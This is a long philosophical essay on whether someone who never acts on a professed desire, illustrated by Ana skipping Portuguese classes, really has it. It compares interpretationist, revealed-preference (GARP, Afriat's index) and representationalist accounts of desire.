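The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kwame Anthony Appiah's 1990 worry that conditions this weak may not be enough to explain what an agent is. A reasoner who clears up a few inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays, would meet them, yet something is clearly wrong with him. The same could be said of an Ana who learns one Portuguese word every New Year's Day. Setting an exact minimum is also a problem because any figure would be arbitrary, as in Dennett's joke about a chess rule that permits *k* illegal moves. Davidson's approach faces a similar difficulty. Labinaz rejects the principle of charity partly because it makes it hard to determine how much rationality an interpreter should assume.

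Cherniak answers that psychology can supply the standard. Some inferences are easy for people and others are very hard, and an interpreter who knows which are which will expect people to make the easy ones and excuse them for missing the rest. We also expect people to connect beliefs more reliably when they have them in mind at the same time. A man who is thinking both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing it ought to conclude that his landlord will be angry. If he never has the two thoughts together, his failure to connect them counts less against saying that he believes both.

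This is a good answer for reasoning, but a weaker one for action. Getting to a free class is easy for Ana, so a theory of what is feasible would make each absence count heavily against her. But people often leave easy things undone. They live for months with a smoke alarm that needs a new battery, and we don't infer that they are indifferent to fire. The interpreter needs to know which easy actions people tend to put off even when they want the result, and a ranking of inferences by difficulty doesn't include that information. It is also unclear whose abilities should set the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Alice is irrational if she misses something that would be obvious to her but not to a typical person. We can likewise ask whether to be stricter with Ana if she is the most punctual person in her office.

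Cherniak also accepts some vagueness. If someone is about to sit on an antique chair, a warning that it is fragile is useful, and there is no time to measure how much weight it would bear. Similarly, a friend deciding whether to buy Ana a Portuguese dictionary for her birthday needs only a rough idea of what she wants. But a rough idea doesn't settle the very cases people argue about, such as the ten idle weeks.

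Perhaps an interpreter can do without a threshold. Siantonas (2023) explains Quine's version of charity as a choice between two unlikely errors, and compares it with Hume's argument about miracles, which asks whether a miracle was more likely than false testimony. Quine's translator asks whether a whole community is more likely to be making elementary mistakes in logic than she is to have mistranslated a word. Ana's interpreter can ask whether it is more likely that she wants to learn and has done nothing for ten weeks, or that he has misread a polite remark. His answer can change as the weeks pass, and he doesn't have to name the week in which she stopped wanting to learn.

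### Building up from a limited agent

Dennett's interpreter first assumes that a person is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downwards. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, argues that there is no principled way to do this. The interpreter would at first predict that a first-year student who knows the rules of logic and wants to pass will score near 100%. The interpreter could lower that prediction by rating how complicated a sentence the student can handle, for instance by counting how many words like "every" and "some" are nested inside one another. But that would still credit her with believing every logical truth that contains no such words, however long. It would also give her the same rating for every subject, although a mathematician who has spent months on a theorem can reason much further about it than about other subjects.

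Jago starts from the bottom. The interpreter first lists the statements that someone's actions and expressed opinions show her to accept. He adds the everyday facts she can observe directly, along with the desires that seem relevant. Then he lets her draw conclusions one at a time, and stops at the smallest number of steps that explains what she does. Call that number δ. She believes φ if she could reach it from the starting list in δ steps, which Jago writes as

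Bel φ = ◇^δ φ

where each ◇ stands for one possible inference. If a woman sees black clouds, thinks they mean rain, and wants to stay dry, it takes very few steps to explain why she picks up her umbrella. There is no need to suppose that she could also prove theorems.

Suppose Ana's list includes that the class meets on Tuesdays at seven, that today is Tuesday, and that the journey takes half an hour. In one step she can conclude that there is a class tonight at seven, and in two that she must leave by half past six. If she arrives on time, the interpreter needs a δ of at least 2. If she is on the sofa at seven and groans when she notices the clock, a smaller δ will do, because she knew everything she needed but hadn't put it together. The interpreter can then explain her absence while still attributing the desire to her. It also doesn't matter that she gets to work on time every morning,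 because Jago lets the interpreter count only the inferences relevant to the behaviour being explained.

The method helps less if Ana says at twenty past six that she has to leave in ten minutes and then doesn't get up. She has already drawn every conclusion she needed, so no value of δ explains why she stays. The interpreter also lists the relevant desires at the start, much as Dennett's interpreter does, and so never tests whether the desire to learn Portuguese belongs on the list.

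Jago admits that stopping after a fixed number of steps has odd results. An interpreter may have to say that someone believes φ, and believes that if φ then ψ, but doesn't believe ψ. He compares this to a row of colour patches running from dark red to light orange. The two ends plainly differ, and although any sharp line between red and orange looks artificial, someone with a particular purpose may have good reason to draw one.

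### Expecting what one would expect of oneself

Richard Grandy proposed another standard in 1973, called the principle of humanity. The interpreter attributes to the other person the attitudes he would have himself in her circumstances, including the mistakes he would make, rather than trying to find her right. Grandy imagined a guest who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The guest can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, but that man is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out of sight in the garden. If we only try to make the guest's remark true, we should take him to mean the man in the garden. The principle of humanity gives the more natural result that he means the man he can see, because any of us might have been fooled by the glass.

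This example may count less against Davidson's principle than against Quine's. According to Lander University's notes on charity, Davidson assumed that a speaker was responding to the same features of the world that we would respond to in similar circumstances.

Under the principle of humanity, "some of the time" means as often as the interpreter would act sensibly himself. A man who once paid for a year at a gym and went twice knows how long a person can go on meaning to do something without doing it. Stich's view that we measure other people against ourselves sets the standard in the same way, and both views have the drawback that different interpreters will reach different verdicts. The man may also never have worked out whether he really wanted to go to the gym. If he can't say what his own unused membership showed about him, imagining himself in Ana's place leaves him with the same question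 about her.

He would do better to find out what Ana does on Tuesdays. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never calling them irrational. They recommend the middle one, which lets us call people irrational only if we have an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they break the rules. Somebody who claims that Ana wants to go and irrationally stays at home should therefore be able to explain how this happens. For example, she may leave the decision until half past six, when she is always tired.

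### Doing without a rationality requirement

Lisa Bortolotti thinks the search for a minimum level of rationality is a mistake. In *Can We Interpret Irrational Behavior?* (2004), she argues that interpretation breaks down when interpreters don't know enough about an agent or its surroundings, or when their rules of thumb for attributing beliefs don't cover the case. Perfectly rational behaviour can be baffling for these reasons, as a grandmaster's sacrifice is to a beginner.

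Irrational behaviour can be easy to interpret. Thagard and Nisbett describe experiments in which people thought that an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45. They were wrong, because small samples vary more, but it is easy to say what they believed. Stich gives the example of a toad that learns from a single encounter to avoid a noxious millipede, but will go on eating metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to leap. He says that, with a bit of anthropomorphism, we can describe the toad as concluding each time that the pellet is good to eat.

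Delusions are a harder test. Bortolotti argues in *Intentionality without Rationality* that Davidson's demand for a background of rationality fails to explain how we can describe delusions as beliefs. Someone with the Capgras delusion, for example, may insist that an impostor has replaced her husband but make no effort to find the real one. Her position is similar to Ana's, since she seems sincere in what she says but does not act as one would expect.

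Bortolotti (2018), in *Agency without rationality*, extends the argument to superstition, prejudice and the ordinary reluctance to change one's mind, none of which stops us from predicting what people will do. She adds that irrational optimism can help people keep pursuing their goals. Ana may have no good reason to think that she will start next week, but without that belief she might have given up Portuguese. These examples are about how well people's beliefs fit the evidence, whereas the condition at issue is about how people act. A superstitious man who refuses to fly on the thirteenth is acting sensibly given his belief, so he is not a counterexample to that condition.

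An interpretationist can also question how missing information helps us interpret someone. Suppose Ana pours water on the floor, and we are baffled until we learn that she is about to lay tiles and wants to see which way the floor slopes. Bortolotti is right that we lacked information, but the information helped because it let us see the act as a means to something Ana wanted. To support her claim, Bortolotti needs cases in which we learn more, become confident about what someone believes and wants, and still find the behaviour just as senseless. The toad and the people in the hospital experiment don't quite provide them, because the toad avoids the millipede, and the people understood the question and were trying to answer it.

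Her best support may come from a point that Thagard and Nisbett make against Dennett. An interpreter can discover that someone regularly follows a faulty rule, and use that rule to predict what she will do. Prediction would then require only regularity, and Cherniak would have been too quick to assume that it requires some rationality. If Ana reliably praises Portuguese at parties and stays at home on Tuesdays, we can predict both even if we can't make sense of the combination.

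But we could predict both equally well by saying that she enjoys talking about Portuguese. To say she wants to *learn* it, we need some connection with learning, even if she only looked up a word or began a lesson and abandoned it. Davidson would require much more before calling her rational, but this may be all that the minimal condition requires for this one desire. If Ana would never do even that much, whatever the opportunity, she doesn't meet the condition.

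## The view that choices show what is wanted

Cherniak, Stich and Bortolotti all treat Ana's remarks as some evidence that she wants to learn Portuguese, and then ask how much inaction would outweigh it. An interpreter who takes the revealed-preference approach ignores the remarks and looks at what she chooses.

One reason is that saying you want something takes less effort than acting on it. Ana can easily tell a colleague over lunch that she would love to learn Portuguese, but going to the class takes up an evening. Someone who didn't care about Portuguese might make the remark but would be much less likely to give up the evening, so attendance is better evidence than talk. Another reason is that a desire that never led anyone to act would not help explain what people do. Economists also have a practical reason, which is that most of their data are records of choices. If a preference simply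 *is* a pattern in someone's choices, economists can't be wrong to infer the preference from the pattern.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates three things called revealed preference theory: a research programme, a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. Economists who accept the last claim usually apply it only to their technical use of "preference". They can still tell a waiter that they prefer red wine and mean something about their state of mind. An interpreter who applies the claim to Ana therefore extends it beyond its usual scope, because she professes a desire in the ordinary sense.

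### From Samuelson to Afriat

In the 1930s, economists explained what people bought by their preferences, or by "utility", a number that is higher for things they like more. Nobody could observe either. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices. Beck quotes his aim as "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis". If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson's main condition was that she should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition, which also rules out longer cycles of preference, yields everything the older theory implied about demand. Economists could again use utility, now as a summary of consistent choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite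 list of purchases.

The condition now in general use is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it using two relations. Let xᵗ be the bundle that someone buys on occasion *t*, let pᵗ be the prices on that occasion, and let pᵗ·y be what a bundle y would cost at those prices. Then

xᵗ R y if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y

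xᵗ P y if pᵗ·xᵗ > pᵗ·y

In the first case she bought xᵗ when y cost no more, and xᵗ is "revealed preferred" to y. In the second y was strictly cheaper, and xᵗ is "strictly revealed preferred" to it. GARP requires that no sequence of purchases satisfies

x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ and xᴷ P x¹

If a chain of purchases shows that someone likes one bundle at least as much as another, she never buys the second when the first is cheaper.

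Anyone who always buys what she likes best, and who always likes having more, will obey GARP. If she broke it, her utilities would have to satisfy U(x¹) ≥ U(x²) ≥ … ≥ U(xᴷ) > U(x¹), so the first bundle would have to be better than itself. Afriat's theorem adds the converse. If a finite set of purchases obeys GARP, some continuous and strictly increasing utility function ranks every purchase as the best the shopper could afford. Many such functions may exist, and the theorem doesn't determine which one is hers.

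### Two purchases that conflict

Suppose a café charges 2 for a coffee and 1 for a bun, and a customer buys four coffees and one bun. The next week, a coffee costs 1 and a bun costs 2, and she buys one coffee and four buns.

| Prices (coffee, bun) | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 9 | 6 | (4,1) |
| (1,2) | 6 | 9 | (1,4) |

Each week she spends 9 when she could have had the other bundle for 6. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, and no single ranking can place each above the other. If she had swapped the two weeks' purchases, each would have cost 6 and the other bundle would have cost 9. Neither purchase would then have revealed a preference between the bundles, so there would have been no conflict.

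Afriat's construction reaches the same result by arithmetic. It gives each purchase a utility *u* and a positive number λ, roughly the worth of an extra unit of money on that occasion, and requires for every pair of purchases *s* and *t* that

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

For the café customer, this means u² ≤ u¹ − 3λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 3λ². Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

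### How far from a stable ranking

With enough data, almost everybody's purchases break GARP somewhere, so economists want to know by how much. Afriat proposed a measure in 1973, now called the critical cost efficiency index. It makes the test more lenient by counting a bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent:

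pᵗ·y ≤ *e* × pᵗ·xᵗ

The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the purchases pass. In the café, the conflict remains as long as 6 is less than 9*e*, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67. A shopper with perfectly consistent purchases scores 1.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show that in at least one of the two weeks the customer could have been just as well off while spending almost a third less, whatever sensible utility function we assume she has. They also show that, on some utility function, she could never have saved materially more than that. This is a more careful claim than saying she wasted a third of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, accepts this reading but objects to talk of waste, since waste needs a fixed standard of well-being and no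 utility function fits all her choices. In his example, the index is 0.8, which would suggest a waste of 20%, but the shopper could have bought the same two bundles for 35% less by buying each at the prices she faced when she bought the other.

Echenique's other example matters more for telling isolated failures from repeated ones. Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes, which he calls Jekyll and Hyde. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8 on the index, because it depends on how severe the worst conflict is and ignores how often conflicts occur. An interpreter who cares about frequency would do better with a measure that Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985, which is based on the largest set of observations that are consistent with one another. To get a consistent set, the interpreter would have to discard one in ten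 of Alice's purchases and five in ten of Bob's.

The index can also miss a conflict altogether. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes using these tests on language models, notes that the index may equal 1 even when GARP fails. This would happen if coffee and buns had both cost 1 in the first week. The two bundles would then have cost exactly the same, so the slightest leniency would remove that comparison and the conflict with it.

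### What forty Tuesdays reveal

On the revealed-preference view, if Ana knew about the class and could have gone, missing it once shows that she preferred to do something else that evening. She has not failed at anything, even if she misses forty classes, because she has consistently made the same choice. She becomes easier to understand the longer she stays away, whereas interpretationists find her harder to understand. Critics complain that the revealed-preference view makes means-end failure impossible.

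On this view, only inconsistent choices count as failure. Suppose Ana takes two buses to the class one week, and the next week turns down a neighbour's lift and stays at home, though the two evenings are otherwise alike. If she prefers a lift to two buses, no stable ranking of her options fits both choices. Someone who attends erratically may therefore look less rational than someone who never attends.

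However, Ana's absences show only how she ranks two ways of spending an evening on the terms available. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells an example from a book by Tom Slee in which a man falls down a remote well and his companion offers to throw him a rope for $1,000,000. The man agrees to pay, which shows that he would rather be poor than dead, but he would still much prefer a free rope. Ana may likewise want to speak Portuguese, but not enough to give up her Tuesday evenings.

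To find out how much she would give up to attend the class, an interpreter has to see what she does when the terms change. If the terms stay the same for forty Tuesdays, he sees only the same comparison repeated. He might learn more from two Tuesdays if the class lasted only half an hour on one and charged a fee on the other.

Choices can mislead in the same way as talk. Acting is usually harder than talking, but people do hard things for an audience too. In *Private and Public Preferences*, the economist Timur Kuran considers someone who joins a riot against the government. It is a truism that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may simply think it dangerous to be seen standing aside. If Ana's manager were Brazilian and took the class himself, her attendance might be no better evidence of what she wants than her remarks are.

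### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, an observer who went only by his choice would conclude that he likes petrol, and would wrongly predict that he will choose it again.

Daniel Hausman has made this kind of objection to economists for decades. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argued that revealed preference is an unclear notion and that economists should abandon it. He thought they were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that they must avoid mentioning subjective states. Choices show what people prefer only if we already know what they believe about their options. This is easy to overlook in the theory of consumer demand, because economists usually assume that shoppers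 know what they are buying.

Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that beliefs are needed only to describe the options. The man chose "what I take to be gin" over going without, rather than petrol over gin, and his preference can still be a pattern in choices described this way. If Ana thinks the class is full, she is choosing between staying at home and crossing town to be sent away, so we can learn nothing from her absence about how she ranks a Portuguese lesson.

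This reply meets the objection but gives up much of what made the approach attractive. Beck points out that people believe countless things about their options, and Thoma includes only the beliefs that would affect their choice. Ana believes that the classroom is warm and that its door is green. The interpreter has to know what Ana cares about to tell that the warmth belongs in the description and the colour doesn't, but that is what he hoped to learn from her choices. He might test this by repainting the door and seeing whether she comes, but nobody could test every feature. Beck is right that in practice the interpreter will start with some idea of her motives.

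Game theory raises a further difficulty, since players have preferences among outcomes they can't directly choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and next best if both cooperate. But neither can select an outcome, because each controls only their own move. Similarly, Ana can choose to spend an evening in class, but she can't directly choose to speak Portuguese. We must infer how she ranks speaking it from her other choices, together with her beliefs about where they would lead.

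Critics also object that if preferences are defined by choices, they can't explain those choices. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for whom "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. On that usage, "Ana stayed at home because she preferred to" means only that she stayed at home because she stayed at home. This is a problem for anyone who adopted the view because they thought desires that are never acted on explain nothing.

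Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation doesn't have to name a cause. It can instead show that many facts fit one pattern, as a single ranking might cover how Ana spends her Tuesdays and holidays and how much she spends on books. This is a reasonable defence when there are many choices to explain, as there usually are in economics, but it doesn't help much in explaining why Ana stayed at home last night.

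### The last apple

Amartya Sen objects, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his example, one apple is left in the bowl at a dinner party. A guest who would like it takes nothing because she doesn't want to take the last one, but she would have taken one if there had been two. So she chooses nothing over an apple, but chooses the apple over nothing once a second apple is available. This breaks the usual conditions of consistent choice, including Samuelson's, although there is nothing odd about her behaviour.

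The natural reply is to redescribe the options. "Taking the last apple" differs from "taking one of two apples", so the guest can prefer the second to having nothing, and having nothing to the first, without contradiction. But if every difference between two occasions may go into the description, no one ever faces the same options twice and no choices can conflict. Ana's refusal of the lift stops being inconsistent once we describe the lift as "a lift with that neighbour". Sen seems to be right that somebody has to look beyond the choices to decide which differences matter.

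Even Afriat's theorem supports him, because applying it requires an assumption about what people want. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any purchases would fit a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles. The café customer's choices conflict only because we assume that for any bundle there is a slightly different one she would like better. This is a modest assumption about people who buy coffee and buns.

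### Changing tastes

The café customer's tastes may have changed. If she preferred coffee in the first week and buns in the second, she chose the best option available to her both times. Echenique observes that sufficiently unstable preferences can fit any data. An economist who assumes that tastes have changed whenever choices conflict will never find an inconsistency.

Economists have usually replied by assuming that tastes do not change. Echenique recalls that Gary Becker and George Stigler compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, and that Steven Landsburg used revealed preference theory in 1981 to argue that British consumers' preferences had been stable from 1900 to 1955. Such evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who grow richer can still afford their old bundles of goods but could not have afforded their new ones earlier, so their choices are unlikely to conflict even if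 their tastes have changed.

A person's choices can also vary a good deal while their ranking stays stable. Polisson and Quah consider someone who buys more food during a festival, when prices are higher, than in ordinary weeks. She could have saved money by feasting at another time, but her purchases still obey GARP, because she is free to choose when to live well. Similarly, Ana could take intensive courses in summer and do nothing in winter without her preferences changing.

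How long to treat tastes as fixed is a matter of judgement, which is easier when evidence other than the choices suggests a change. If Ana went to the class every week until her daughter was born in March and never afterwards, few people would call her inconsistent. If she went every other Tuesday and nothing else in her life followed that pattern, an interpreter could still credit her with two alternating sets of tastes, but he could predict what she would do next only by counting weeks.

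## The view that desires are inner states that need not show in action

An interpreter who can predict Ana only by counting weeks has found a pattern in her choices but not what produces it. Representationalists think beliefs and desires are among the causes of that pattern. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) describe a belief as a particular relation to a mental representation, an inner item with a content, something like a sentence in a computer's memory. A desire would be a different relation to the same sort of item. This explains why people can want, doubt or hope for anything they can believe, since the same representation plays a different role in each case.

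The strongest argument for the view is that a cause can be present without its usual effects. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, gives the example of polio. Doctors first recognised the disease by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, and it also made sense to say that someone with none of them had it. "Polio" had always meant whatever normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. If wanting to learn Portuguese is likewise whatever normally leads people to take language classes and study grammar books, Ana's absences from class do not disprove that she wants to learn it, just as a lack of symptoms does not disprove polio.

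### What might block a desire

A tired speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language. The linguist Noam Chomsky called this knowledge her competence, and what she says, including her slips, her performance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly distinguish storing a representation from accessing it. In one case they discuss, someone reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only on reaching it. On their account, the driver believed all along that the bridge would be closed, but that belief didn't reach the processes that chose the route. Ana might likewise have a desire that comes to mind whenever a colleague mentions Lisbon but never at six o'clock on a Tuesday.

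The comparison has a limit. We credit the tired speaker with a grammar because most of her sentences follow it, but Ana has not been to a single class, so her interpreter needs to say what is stopping her.

Philosophers discuss this kind of obstacle under the name of masking. A simple account of dispositions holds that

x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M if C came about

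The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) presents a counterexample by Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. A glass in thick packing material would not break if someone struck it, but it still seems fragile. The packing masks its fragility. In C. B. Martin's example, the interference removes the property itself, because a device makes a live electrical wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A fear of classrooms could affect Ana in either way. It might keep her at home although she still wants to go, or it might remove the desire at half past six every Tuesday and let it return on Wednesday.

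Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. By the same reasoning, Ana is not disposed to go to the class, only to go if she loses her fear. Her case is also harder, because the fear is part of her, while the packing is outside the glass. According to *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, philosophers disagree about whether anything inside an object can interfere with its dispositions in these ways.

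Representationalists have a good answer to this, and I think it is better than their rivals' answer. They say that Ana's desire and her fear are separate states, so the fear is outside the desire even though both are inside her. Anyone who equates the desire with Ana's overall tendency to act can't say this, because that tendency already includes the effects of the fear.

Masks can be partial, though, and forty weeks is a long time. If the fear left Ana one chance in ten of going on any given Tuesday, the probability that she would miss all forty classes would be

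(9/10)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. An interpreter who blames the fear has to suppose that it is nearly total. He should then expect to see it elsewhere, for instance when her firm sends her on a first-aid course.

### Super-spartans and weather watchers

Putnam attacked logical behaviourism with a story about pain. He imagined "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and sometimes mention it in a pleasant, even voice. After millions of years, their children are born with the same self-control. Putnam then imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't admit to feeling pain and pretend not to know the word.

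If Putnam's story is coherent, saying that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, even with "normally" or "probably" added. Pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals. Lewis allowed an individual to be in a state without its usual effects, so long as most of his kind showed them, whereas Putnam's story removes the effects from a whole community.

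The story is about pain, but it also involves a desire. A super-super-spartan thinks that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and then that he mustn't, because it would disgrace his family. He wants to scream but never does. So if we grant the story, it also shows that someone could have a desire all his life without ever acting on it. It doesn't show that he could have the desire without being disposed to act on it, since he would presumably scream if he stopped caring about his family's honour.

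Galen Strawson argued that even a disposition to act is not essential to desire. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description of the "weather watchers", intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and profoundly interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, and can hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains, but they cannot act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Strawson thought that such creatures were conceivable, and that some people with neurological injuries might be in a similar position.

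Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, rejects the reply that the weather watchers are disposed to act because they would bring out the sun if they could. The objection, which seems right, is that this makes the triggering conditions for a disposition too broad. If they can include gaining whatever powers one lacks, anyone with a desire automatically has a disposition to act on it, and the theory is no longer informative about desire. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, also accepts that the weather watchers defeat the view of wanting as a disposition to act, but questions Strawson's further claim that wanting is by its nature tied to pleasure.

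Both stories explain why nobody acts. The spartans' ideology forbids it, and the weather watchers are rooted in place. Neither obstacle applies to Ana, who can walk to the bus stop and has no code of honour forbidding evening classes. The stories show that her absences alone can't rule out the desire, but they give no reason to think she has it.

### Ana under different accounts of desire

Suppose Ana goes quiet to listen when strangers on the tram speak Portuguese, feels a pang when someone mentions the class, and thinks it would be good to learn the language. But she has done nothing in forty weeks to learn it. Whether she wants to learn it depends on what a desire is.

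Michael Smith holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Pineda-Oliva (2021) calls this general approach the default position in philosophy, though others have recently challenged it. Smith's account doesn't require Ana to have acted, since someone can want a yellow mango and not feel like going to the shop. But it does require that she would act if it were easier, or if a competing desire went away. On this account, the pang and the listening on the tram are only side effects. If no change in her circumstances would get her to open a book, the account implies that she doesn't want to learn.

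The account has trouble with changes in mood. A parent may be less ready to help a child when sleepy than when wide awake, without caring any less about the child's welfare. Ana might be much less disposed to go out after a bad day at work. If the strength of her desire to learn Portuguese just is the strength of her disposition to act on it, the desire is weaker on bad days. It is more natural to say that she wants to learn it as much as ever but that the desire influences her less.

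Timothy Schroeder's account allows for desires that do not show in action. He holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which the brain strengthens whatever led to a good result. Suppose Ana tries out a Portuguese phrase and her colleague understands. On his account, whether she wants to learn Portuguese depends on whether representing that success as progress in the language reinforces what she did just before, not on what she does on Tuesdays or how warmly she talks about learning it.

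Schroeder reached this view from neuroscience. He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the action, pleasure and attention we associate with desire, much as a virus is the common cause of a set of symptoms. Carolyn Morillo had identified the activity of this system with pleasure, but rats deprived of it can still enjoy tastes, which favours Schroeder's account. However, his account implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling glad of them or being moved to do anything about them, provided it learned in the right way. Many philosophers will think that the reward system is an important cause of desires but not what desires are.

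On a cluster account, someone has a desire if she has enough of its typical features, such as acting to satisfy it, taking pleasure in the prospect of what she desires, judging that thing good, and noticing reasons in its favour. No single feature is essential. Ana has three of these four, so she probably wants to learn. A functionalist would look for an inner state that plays enough of these roles, and an interpretationist would ask whether Ana as a whole displays enough of them. Neither can say exactly how much is enough, the same difficulty Cherniak had with "some".

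Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates desires that consist in feeling from goals, and thinks philosophers often confuse the two. On this view, Ana may instead have the feeling without the goal. This fits her well, and it would explain why her friends, who hear about the feeling, keep expecting her to act as if she had the goal.

### The case against dispositions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main opponent is Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions to act, feel and think that we associate with believing it. They object that this view can describe what believers do but can't explain it. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, since something has to hit it. A disposition to behave likewise needs a mental event to set it off, and something must underlie the disposition. They see no prospect of matching each belief to a kind of brain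 state. If a representation underlies the disposition, then representations cause the behavior, and the dispositionalist has conceded the point.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the example of an experiment from the 1950s in which people sorted playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of what people believed they had to do, since the second description includes negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist could say that the groups had different dispositions, but this only restates the result.

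They also cite Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, in which people did a dull task and then agreed to tell others it was fun. Those who were paid $1 to lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who were paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, a dollar was too little to justify lying, so people relieved their discomfort by coming to believe they hadn't lied. If attitudes change in this way, Ana's inaction may be altering the desire it is supposed to be evidence about. After thirty missed classes, she might find it more comfortable to decide that Portuguese is not for her.

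These arguments strongly support the claim that explaining behaviour requires representations. They are less decisive about what a belief *is*, because a dispositionalist could treat representations as the mechanism that gives people their dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should identify beliefs with whatever figures in the best explanations of those dispositions. But nearly all their evidence concerns belief, and they extend their conclusion to desire only as a working assumption.

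Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representationalists are committed to a cartoon sketch of how the mind works. He asks which representations play the relevant causal role. Ana's stored representation might be about speaking Portuguese, living in Lisbon, or being someone who speaks languages. Each would give her a different desire, and nobody yet knows how to tell which one she has.

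### Evidence apart from action

If Ana can have a desire that never shows in what she does, an interpreter may seem free to attribute it to her whatever happens. Putnam expected behaviourists to make this complaint about his super-super-spartans. He answered that although we couldn't detect their pain from overt behaviour *alone*, there are other kinds of evidence.

Putnam imagined that scientists discover waves coming from human brains and find a simple way to decode them into English. The decoded sentences match what people say they were thinking. The scientists then point their instruments at the super-super-spartans and read complaints about unbearable pain. Coherent English could hardly appear by chance, whereas a mere spike of electrical activity could have almost any cause. Physicists reason the same way when they infer from the spectrum of sunlight that there is cadmium in the sun,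 although nobody has heated cadmium there to check. The conclusion could still be wrong, and Putnam agreed that scientists would have to think again if they found a second set of waves that decoded into gloating about how the first set had fooled the Earthlings.

Nobody can read Ana's desires from her brain like this, though researchers try something comparable when they train probes on the internal states of AI models. But there is already some evidence of attitudes that doesn't depend on whether people act on them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that smokers' belief that they are getting nicotine affects their cravings and reward learning more than the nicotine does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose using response times, because retrieving a stored belief should usually be faster than inferring a new one. For desire, an interpreter could test whether Ana notices Portuguese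 words when she is busy with something else, remembers them unusually well, and looks disappointed when she hears that the class has closed.

Each of these results would have other explanations. The words might catch her attention because she feels guilty about the class, and people also remember what they dread. Several results together would be more convincing, particularly if they distinguished Ana from colleagues who merely like the sound of the language. The interpreter can also test a proposed mask by trying to remove it. If he blames her fear of classrooms, he can arrange for a teacher to teach her at home. If she turns that down too, and he replies that she must also be afraid of teachers, he is acting like Dennett's interpreter, who found a new excuse for her every week.

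### Whether people think of beliefs as inner causes

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, looked for evidence that ordinary people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour and found very little. Representationalists often assume that common sense supports their view. Jerry Fodor stipulated that ordinary people think of beliefs this way, and thought it vulgar to squabble about intuitions.

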